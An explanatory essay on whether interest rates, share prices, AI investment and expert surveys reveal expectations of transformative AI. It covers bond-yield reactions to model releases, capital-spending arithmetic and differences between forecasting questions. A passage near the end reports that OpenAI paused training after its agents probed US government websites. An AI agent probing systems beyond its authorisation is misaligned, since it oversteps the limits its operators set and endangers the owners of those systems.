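| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
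| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without competition, the one-year rate hardly moves, because transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. When shares are proportional to wealth, the rate rises to between 10% and 16%. If real savers behaved this way, even short-term rates would show whether they expected transformative AI.

But the model also has households saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result depends heavily on the assumption that bonds don't count toward the wealth that gives households a claim on AI labor. If they did, lenders would no longer need compensation for giving up that claim. Interest rates would then match the return on productive capital, which falls in the model as households accumulate more of it. The same rush to save could therefore lower rates instead of raising them.

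Maresca's next paper reached the opposite result, using a different model in which investors are not all alike. According to its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. He warns against treating long-term bond yields as a measure of whether markets expect transformative AI. Similarly, the bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates for some years by making people save more as a precaution, even if it eventually raises growth.

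These models disagree about who gains from AI and how people protect themselves if they expect to lose. An office worker who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save, however fast the economy grows. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, so their expectations matter most, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting everyone. The second point is plausible in the long run, but a worker can lose her wages years before any of the new wealth reaches her.

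### Could so many investors be wrong?

If the objections to the formula are right, the low rates of early 2023 needn't mean either that transformative AI was far off or that investors were mistaken. Investors may have expected it soon and been right not to demand higher rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether a market price is correct without also testing the theory of what the price should be.

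If the theory holds, it is hard to believe that investors would overlook a mistake this large. A rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of the roughly $17 trillion of American government debt then in private hands by about 12%, or $2 trillion. About half of the loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run. Anyone who saw the rise coming could sell such bonds short by borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price.

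One commenter on the post replied that a price can only reflect what traders have thought about. In his view, traders have studied company revenues in detail, but hardly any have a probability of transformative AI in mind when they price a bond. Others found this implausible given so much publicity about AI. A more moderate version of the objection seems right, namely that some investors have a view of the next five or ten years but almost none try to forecast technology 30 years ahead. If so, bond prices are much better evidence against transformative AI by the early 2030s than against its arrival in 2050.

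The few who hold such views may be unable to move bond prices. A commenter familiar with the trading firm Jane Street, where many employees read about AI risk, said that it doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find an investor willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors who short bonds can run out of money if rates fall before they rise. People who expect AI to succeed can buy shares in AI companies instead, which may push up share prices without correcting the bond market.

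The commenters also argued about how quickly investors had noticed Covid-19. American shares began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020, weeks after some people in the commenters' circle had started preparing for a pandemic. Critics took this as proof that investors can miss a public danger. Defenders answered that in January it was still unclear whether countries would contain the virus, and that shares began to fall just as several countries outside China reported growing outbreaks. Even if the critics were right, investors were weeks late, whereas investors who were wrong about AI in 2023 would have to stay wrong for years.

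An investor who followed the economists' advice at the start of 2023 and bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds would have done well so far. The economists mention a fund of such bonds whose price falls by about 20% for each one-point rise in rates. The rise from 1.6% to 3.19% would have cut its price by roughly 30%, before the interest and inflation adjustments that a short seller has to pay. The bet would have paid just as much if inflation and public debt had caused the whole rise, so the profit doesn't show that other investors have come to expect transformative AI.

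## How bond and share prices react to AI news

Many things besides AI move interest rates, so economists also look at how yields change in the weeks around AI news, such as model releases. Other events move yields in those weeks too, but their effects should roughly cancel out over many releases, unless those events tend to coincide with the releases.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released their main models. By Chow and colleagues' argument, a release that makes transformative AI look closer should raise long-term yields, but yields fell.

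### What happened around 30 releases

Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early (METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did), but a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead could more easily have other causes.

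The releases also crowd together. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, when every trading day was within 30 trading days of some release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases:

change in yield on day t = sum of a(t − τ) over nearby releases + other news

Here τ is the date of a release, and a(j) is the typical effect j trading days after a release, or before it if j is negative. The sum of a(j) over the window is the total change associated with one release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

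### Testing against chance

Yields move all the time, so they would fall around many randomly chosen sets of 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to see whether the actual falls were unusually large.

In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random release dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real set, and measured the change in yields around them. The p-value is roughly the share of sets with a result at least as extreme as the real one in the same direction, doubled because a large rise would have been as remarkable as a large fall.

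The time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the clustering of the releases, which matters because one company's launch may lead another to launch sooner. But the test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

They also had to allow for the number of bonds they tested, since with enough maturities one is likely to show a large fall by chance. Their correction compares the most extreme result among all the bonds with the most extreme result in each imaginary draw.

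With windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the corrected p-value is 0.039 by permutation and 0.080 by time shift. With 30 trading days on either side, it is 0.132 and 0.150. Only one of the four is below the usual threshold of 0.05. To get a single figure per test, Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of its two p-values, which gives 0.078 for permutation and 0.160 for time shift. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is therefore suggestive but not strong.

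### Releases that moved the AGI date

The evidence is stronger for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the 30 dates by whether the Metaculus median for the stricter AGI question moved earlier or later in the surrounding 15 trading days on each side. It moved earlier around 17 and later around 13. These are the corrected p-values for the change in yields around each group:

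| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that moved the AGI date earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved the AGI date later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. With the shorter window, the rankings matched fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all bonds. With the longer window, the p-value was 0.441, so the match may not last, or six weeks of other news may have hidden it.

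The March 2023 releases of GPT-4 and the first Claude model are a particular concern because they came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could also have moved yields. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates from their analysis of 17 releases, yields still fell around the rest, although the result was no longer statistically significant for some combinations. The falls in longer-term yields also remained significant after the researchers controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

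If the falls are real and AI caused them, investors had not priced in everything they learned around these dates. Because the result is an average, it can't show whether investors had priced in a particular release, such as GPT-5. It also doesn't show how much future progress investors had already priced into yields. Yields could have moved by ten basis points whether investors had given AGI by 2035 a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

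Yields also move in the same direction oddly often, since investors who keep underestimating AI should raise their expectations until good and bad surprises balance. One possible explanation is that investors didn't know when the next model would come, so a release was good news in itself. Yields would then fall on a release and drift back up in the weeks without one, but 2025 had few such weeks.

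Another puzzle is that yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that moved the forecast AGI date later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. Its probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. But that probability had stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all of these changes came from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of those releases were in the slower group.

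### Why good AI news might lower yields

The first version of the study covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. The trade publication Risk.net reported it under the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, and said bond investors were unconvinced that AI would be transformative. Because yields react at all, Andrews and Farboodi now conclude almost the opposite, that investors take the possibility seriously.

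That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Andrews and Farboodi call AI transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, a much lower bar than the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues require. Even so, a change of a tenth of a percentage point could reflect ordinary concerns about jobs or inflation.

In the simplest model, where everyone shares in growth, yields fall because investors expect to be poorer than they previously thought or consider an extreme outcome less likely, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. For this model to explain the results, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

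In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought he would find growth expectations rising, if anything. Farboodi suggested in the same article that investors may fear AI will displace workers and hold back consumption, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for this.

The model's figures are hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. Unless other news kept pushing that chance back up, investors must have started with at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. The multiplication exaggerates the total because the windows overlap, so many days are counted more than once. But even a fraction of the total would be a large change for investors to make in response to improvements in AI.

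A smaller chance of an extreme outcome also can't be the whole explanation. An outcome that makes money worthless would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage. Around the releases, ordinary bonds maturing in nine or more years gained more than inflation-linked ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. Investors may therefore also have expected lower long-run inflation.

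Other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises. In Maresca's second model, described earlier, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), interest rates can fall without workers becoming poorer, because shareholders save a larger part of their wealth when AI makes them richer, and the extra savings push rates down.

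### Could AI make government debt safer?

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth should lower US yields by improving the government's finances. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on benefits and other mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

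They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points, though they give 101 elsewhere in the same article. An extra 0.5 points would hold the debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. If they are right, a tiny increase in expected growth would be enough to lower yields by ten basis points. Their figures already account for the usual upward effect of faster growth on interest rates.

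Their argument gets some support from evidence that investors react to fiscal news. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, notes that Treasury bonds sell off when such news is bad and that investors now pay a smaller premium for the bonds' safety. But growth may affect yields by much less than 70 basis points. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that two points of extra growth, twenty times the growth behind the 70-point estimate, would lower the compensation investors demand for default risk by enough to offset 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in interest rates. The estimates differ partly because Kung, Lustig and Paron also count lower expected inflation.

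Andrews and Farboodi's data give this explanation little support. If investors had come to see the government as safer, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, but the price of five-year insurance showed no clear pattern. Corporate bond yields also fell around the faster releases, and the gap between corporate and government yields didn't widen. An explanation that covers safe lending in general, such as more saving by the wealthy, therefore fits better than one that covers only the government. It is harder to rule out that AI news also made large companies look safer.

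Kung, Lustig and Paron themselves raise a further, political objection. Congress could spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Bondholders would then gain little from faster growth.

Treasury yields rose during 2026 even though they had tended to fall around earlier AI releases. Both can be true because borrowing to build data centres affects yields gradually, so a comparison of the weeks around each release would miss most of the effect. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect AI companies to keep needing large amounts of finance, which adds to the long-term debt that investors must absorb. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and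 compared it to a federal stimulus. MSCI is more cautious in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), arguing that this borrowing pushes up Treasury yields most if investors see AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries, and that many of those bonds have started to pay a more typical corporate premium.

### The opposite reaction to open-weight models

Nearly all the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that runs them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added more releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The resulting sample has 23 open and 24 closed models.

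Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones, measured over windows of 15 trading days on each side. The rise was less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, but the difference between the two groups had a p-value below 0.01. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved in the same directions, but by less. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average change was close to zero.

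This makes yields a less reliable gauge of AI progress. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors who cared only about how soon AGI would arrive should have reacted to both in the same direction. Investors may instead care about who profits. Open models cost less to use than closed ones of similar ability, and their benefits may spread to more companies, which might then borrow to invest in their own AI. A closed model leaves more of the profit with its owner, which fits the explanation based on wealthy savers.

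The difference could also be a fluke. Björkegren compared the releases in several other ways, including by the models' performance and country of origin, and only openness made much difference. The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one of them is to show a large difference by chance. He also found that his 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the right value about 91% or 92% of the time.

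The two studies also disagree about Metaculus. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus AGI date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi's clearest result was that yields fell mainly around releases that moved the date earlier. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the pattern remained but was less statistically significant. The finding therefore depends partly on which models count as major releases, and neither study covers any released in 2026.

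### Why share prices are harder to read

Unlike a government bond's price, a share's price depends on how much the company will earn as well as how much investors value future money. AI news can change both at once, and the effects can cancel out.

Suppose a company will make a single payout in ten years and investors discount it at 8% a year. A new AI model leads them to expect a payout 10% larger, but also to demand a return of 9%. The share price is multiplied by 1.10 × (1.08 ÷ 1.09)^10, or about 1.003, so it barely moves even though investors now expect more from AI.

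News can also help one company at another's expense. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Investors had begun to question how much AI companies would need to spend. A capable, cheap model was a sign of AI progress, but it looked bad for a company that sells chips.

The lack of a clear signal in share prices is therefore unsurprising. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around releases than at other times, whether the AGI date had moved earlier or later. Björkegren saw hints that technology shares did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but his results were too noisy to support a conclusion. Investors may have already priced in these releases, or their reactions may have cancelled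 out.

Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance. A worker who fears losing her job to AI could buy them because they would pay off if that happened. She might accept a high price even if she doesn't think this is likely, so a high share price doesn't necessarily mean that investors are confident about AI.

### What AI spending implies about growth

Companies' investment may be more informative than a few weeks of share prices. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They expected it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, and asked how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

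They treat the 2022 figure as the amount needed to replace equipment as it wore out. At a depreciation rate of 25% a year, that implies a stock of equipment worth $620 billion. In their model, if AI equipment and the work done with it become m times as productive, the companies want m times as much equipment. They buy the extra at once and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is therefore:

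620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

This gives m = 2.69, so productivity in the AI sector has to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Because the sector was only about 3% of the economy, this adds about 5% to American GDP by 2030. That is still far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expects. He estimates, from a study of individual work tasks, that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years.

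The result depends on money that companies have not yet spent. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, and Wachter and Wachter's estimate for that year makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matches the 2026 forecast, m falls to about 2.4.

Their larger growth figures depend on an assumption about future breakthroughs. They suppose that AI has a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and again in 2030:

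| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not from the spending data, and they cite Metaculus and the 2023 survey of AI researchers to show how uncertain forecasts are. The two larger scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that those forecasts are right. The spending itself supports only the 5%, and the calculation doesn't require AI to reach human level.

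Even the 5% is only what would justify the spending, and the companies could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies built far more fibre-optic capacity than their customers turned out to need. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win most of the same market. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The productivity increase needed was still 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the scale of the investment.

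According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, all the growth in capital investment by American public companies since early 2024 came from companies that are positive about AI, while investment by the rest shrank slightly. The rest may still expect a lot from AI, since a company can rent computing power without building a data centre.

### What share valuations assume

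For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In a standard formula, the dividend yield equals the return investors demand minus the growth they expect in dividends. The S&P 500's dividend yield was about 1.06% in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter put the required return at about 8% after inflation: 2.7% on a safe 30-year bond plus roughly 5% for the risk of holding shares. Expected dividend growth is then about 7% a year, which in their model corresponds to a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity.

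Small changes to the inputs make a large difference. If investors demand only 3% extra for holding shares, expected growth falls to about 5%. Dividends also exclude share buybacks. If buybacks are worth 2% of the market's value each year, total profits can grow two percentage points more slowly and still justify the price. The formula can't separate AI from everything else that large companies do, so the 7% is a rough measure of optimism about American business as a whole.

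High share prices may also partly sustain themselves. In Caballero's model, interest rates fall during an AI boom, which supports both high share prices and further investment in AI. Share prices could then be high even if investors expect less growth than the formula implies.

If Wachter and Wachter are right about growth, bond yields are a poor measure of how much growth investors expect. In their model, with moderate risk aversion and AI making up almost the whole economy, expected growth rises by nearly four percentage points a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, from 3.6% to 4.2%. A jump in productivity is unlikely in any one year, and if it doesn't come, investors value a safe payment as much as before. The extra return they demand on shares rises by about three points, because shares would pay off most when everyone was already rich.

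## How much of the gap comes from the question asked

Each group has been predicting the date of a different event. A system that reached the easiest of the milestones below might not be able to do anyone's job, while the hardest would require machines to do every job at least as well as people.

### Six milestones side by side

| Milestone | 50% date | Physical skill? | Low cost? | Public proof? | Panel's agreement? |
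|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | No |
| FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI: four tests, including school mathematics and a video game | September 2027 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, general AI: four harder tests, including two hours of hostile questioning by judges | November 2030 | Yes, building a model car | No | Yes | No |
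| LEAP's AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | No | At most five times human cost | Must be on sale | Yes |
| Automated Coder: a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | November 2027 to January 2030 | No | No set limit | No | No |

The HLMI and FAOL dates are from December 2024, the LEAP experts' date is from spring 2026, and the others are from August and October 2026.

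The same machine could reach these milestones years apart. HLMI and FAOL only have to be feasible. Grace and colleagues define "feasible", for a list of narrower tasks, as something that one of the best-resourced labs could do within a year if it chose to. An Automated Coder has to exist, but its owner could keep it secret. For Metaculus, somebody has to announce the system. For LEAP, a company has to sell it and most of the panel has to agree that it is AGI.

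LEAP's standard of ability is lower than HLMI's because it excludes physical work and allows some failures and a higher cost. Machines that met the HLMI standard would almost certainly meet LEAP's, although LEAP requires one system that does everything, while HLMI could be a collection of specialised machines. LEAP's date should therefore be earlier, unless selling the system and convincing the panel takes many years. But LEAP's experts say 2050 and the published researchers say 2042, so the difference in required ability makes the gap harder to explain.

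If we use the researchers' other date, 2098, LEAP's experts look far more optimistic than the researchers. LEAP's definition refers both to occupations, as FAOL does, and to the tasks within them, as HLMI does, so neither FAOL nor HLMI is obviously the right comparison.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in every round of ESPAI:

| Round | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Gap |
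|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from one group being more expert or cautious than the other.

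If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers' answers put it later, at both low and high probabilities. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Adamczewski reads the 80% dates from the published curves as 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL.

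Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 round couldn't fully explain the gap either.

Researchers may not think of a job as just a set of tasks. Someone might believe that AI will be able to draft any contract and answer any legal question, but doubt that it could run a law firm, which requires deciding what work needs doing and noticing when it has gone wrong. Strictly speaking, running the firm is also a task. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who talked through their answers aloud, which makes misreading less likely. But respondents can understand both definitions and still picture something smaller when they read "task".

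Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. Someone who has just said that a particular job won't be automatable until 2120 can't consistently say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The HLMI group wasn't prompted to look for the hardest task. If this explains much of the gap, the later dates may be the more carefully considered ones.

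Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption can't explain much of the gap by itself. On the published curves, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if there is no such disruption, and FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least half the chance of reaching 2051 without a major disruption. For the FAOL figure to be as low as 20%, the researchers would have to see at most a 40% chance of avoiding a major disruption by 2051, and so at least a 60% chance of one.

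A future survey could test the last two explanations by giving the instruction about disruption, or the preliminary questions about jobs, to a random half of each group.

AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in its definitions of both high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor (FAOL). Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A deployment requirement would be a good reason to forecast a later date, since companies can take decades to adopt a technology, but the survey question didn't include one.

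The FAOL date also represents the researchers less well than the HLMI date does. Adamczewski found that their probabilities of FAOL arriving by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The average reaches 50% early in the next century because the two groups offset each other, but few researchers hold a view close to that average. Among respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, apparently because some wrote enormous numbers to mean "never".

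Most readers see only the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The usual statement that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s is accurate for the HLMI question but not for the FAOL question.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

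In 2023, researchers who named a year for HLMI gave a date 17 years earlier than those who estimated probabilities for fixed years. The difference already appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tables, the median researcher who named years put a 10% chance of HLMI five years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. The median researcher who estimated probabilities gave a 10% chance at ten years and a 50% chance at 40, twice as long in both cases.

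The effect appears even when the question is about a familiar job. Some researchers estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others named the year in which that chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them said 2043 or earlier.

One plausible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Someone asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero, and for FAOL the median respondent did.

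AI Impacts produced a 17-year gap within one group of researchers by changing the form of the answer. That is larger than the gaps between superforecasters and experts, who were 14 years apart on advanced AI in the 2022 tournament and three years apart on AGI on LEAP in 2026. The form of the answer doesn't explain the 14-year gap, because both groups in the tournament answered in the same form. But a gap of that size between two separate surveys could easily come from how the surveys collected their answers.

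LEAP mixed the two forms by asking panelists for the probability that AGI would come before 2100 and then, assuming it did, for the year. Metaculus users can see both the years and the probabilities as they draw their curves. Adamczewski mentions a more radical interpretation of such results, that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable" and people partly make it up when asked.

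### Turning LEAP's date into an ordinary median

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on agreement before 2100, so it can't be compared directly with the Metaculus dates. Once the 80% chance of that agreement is included, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures give about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between those years.

At the ordinary median the overall chance is 50%, so the conditional probability must be 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. A straight line between the conditional figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065 reaches that level in 2057.

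The result depends heavily on the 80%. With the conditional dates unchanged, and a straight line from 75% in 2065 to 100% in 2100, other values would give these medians:

| Chance before 2100 | Conditional probability needed | Ordinary median |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.6% | 2052 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 60% | 83.3% | 2077 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |

Two forecasters could both give 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century, and still have unconditional medians 25 years apart. This could happen if one is nearly sure that AGI will come this century and the other gives it a 60% chance.

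The calculation treats the group's medians as if they belonged to one person, and medians taken across people don't combine exactly. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, assuming before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 25%. The error disappears if the panelists most confident that AGI will come at all also expect it soonest, because the same person then has the median answer in every column. That seems likely to be roughly true of real panelists, so 2057 is probably not far off. The institute could check this by doing the multiplication for each panelist separately.

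The conversion widens the gap with Metaculus, measured against the stricter question's median, from about 20 years to about 27. The ESPAI dates need no conversion, but the curves behind them all eventually rise towards 100%, so a researcher who thinks HLMI may never be feasible can express this only through very late dates.

### Wars, laws and pauses

The groups haven't all made the same kind of forecast. A forecast of when human-level AI could arrive if nothing gets in the way will normally be earlier than a forecast of when it will arrive.

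Respondents to ESPAI's HLMI question had to assume no major disruption to science, which presumably excludes a world war. It is less clear whether they thought this also excluded a law limiting the training of large models or a company's six-month pause. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no such laws or pauses.

Metaculus makes neither assumption. If a war or a ban delays general AI by ten years, the question resolves ten years later, and a forecaster who ignored the risk loses points. By October 2025, users of Anthony's question on weakly general AI had listed factors they thought mattered, including a Chinese war over Taiwan, delays in getting permits and grid connections, and export controls on chips. The war had 27 votes, but it was labelled as making the expected date earlier, and the list also includes at least one joke. LEAP's question doesn't exclude disruption either.

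A forecaster can hold one consistent view and still give different answers to different questions. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of a milestone by the end of 2029 if nobody slows development, and a one-in-three chance of a pause long enough to delay it past that date. Under the AI Futures Project's assumption of no slowdown, her answer is 60%. Under Metaculus's rules, which allow for a pause, it is 0.60 × 2/3, or 40%. Her median date therefore moves from before the end of 2029 to after it.

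In earlier years most forecasters could treat this as a technicality, because no leading company had stopped training for safety reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast for 2030, but these pauses show that companies will sometimes stop training, and a longer, industry-wide halt is easier to imagine now than when researchers answered ESPAI in December 2024.

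Some AI researchers also support slowing down, though they don't decide whether companies pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2024 round, researchers split evenly on which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing slower progress, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since then, or the difference may come from the questions, because a researcher can find slower progress reassuring without wanting anyone to enforce it.

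Pauses are most likely when AGI is close, because alarming abilities lead companies and governments to stop. Assuming uninterrupted progress therefore distorts the early part of a forecast most. It also makes the forecast harder to test. If no Automated Coder exists by 2030 after a two-year pause, the AI Futures Project can fairly say that its forecast assumed no pause, while Metaculus users who expected general AI by then will have been wrong.

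### What is left when the question is the same

Wording affects the gap between published researchers and superforecasters more than any other. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 as their conditional date, which becomes roughly 2054 if their curve has the same shape as the experts'. This is about 12 years later than the researchers' HLMI date and 44 years earlier than their FAOL date. The two groups haven't answered the same question, so we can't say which expects human-level AI sooner.

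Experts and superforecasters disagree little on LEAP, where both groups answered the same questions. Their AGI forecasts were three years apart. They also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The public said 2037, so groups can still differ clearly when the wording is identical.

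The difference between the questions explains only a small part of the disagreement between Metaculus users and LEAP's panel. The Metaculus tests are easier than LEAP's in most respects, so part of the 27-year gap must be the time between passing four tests and outperforming professionals in every office job. But Metaculus users don't seem to think this takes long. They forecast the first superintelligent AI around January 2030, and such a system should easily meet LEAP's standard of ability. Even if it took five more years for a company to sell the system and for the panel to accept it, a gap of more than 20 years would remain. Assumptions about disruption can't explain that gap, because neither question excludes disruption. The estimate is rough, because far fewer Metaculus users forecast superintelligence than general AI.

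The AI Futures Project disagrees with LEAP's experts by at least as much. Its best-known dates are so early because they are for an Automated Coder, a much narrower achievement than AGI. But in November its forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, to which the median expert gave only about a 20% chance by 2039. A 50% chance of a pause that completely blocked this progress would lower the project's figures to 17% to 33%, still for a date 11 years earlier. Some of this difference arises because the LEAP panel answered before METR published its findings on the acceleration at Anthropic.

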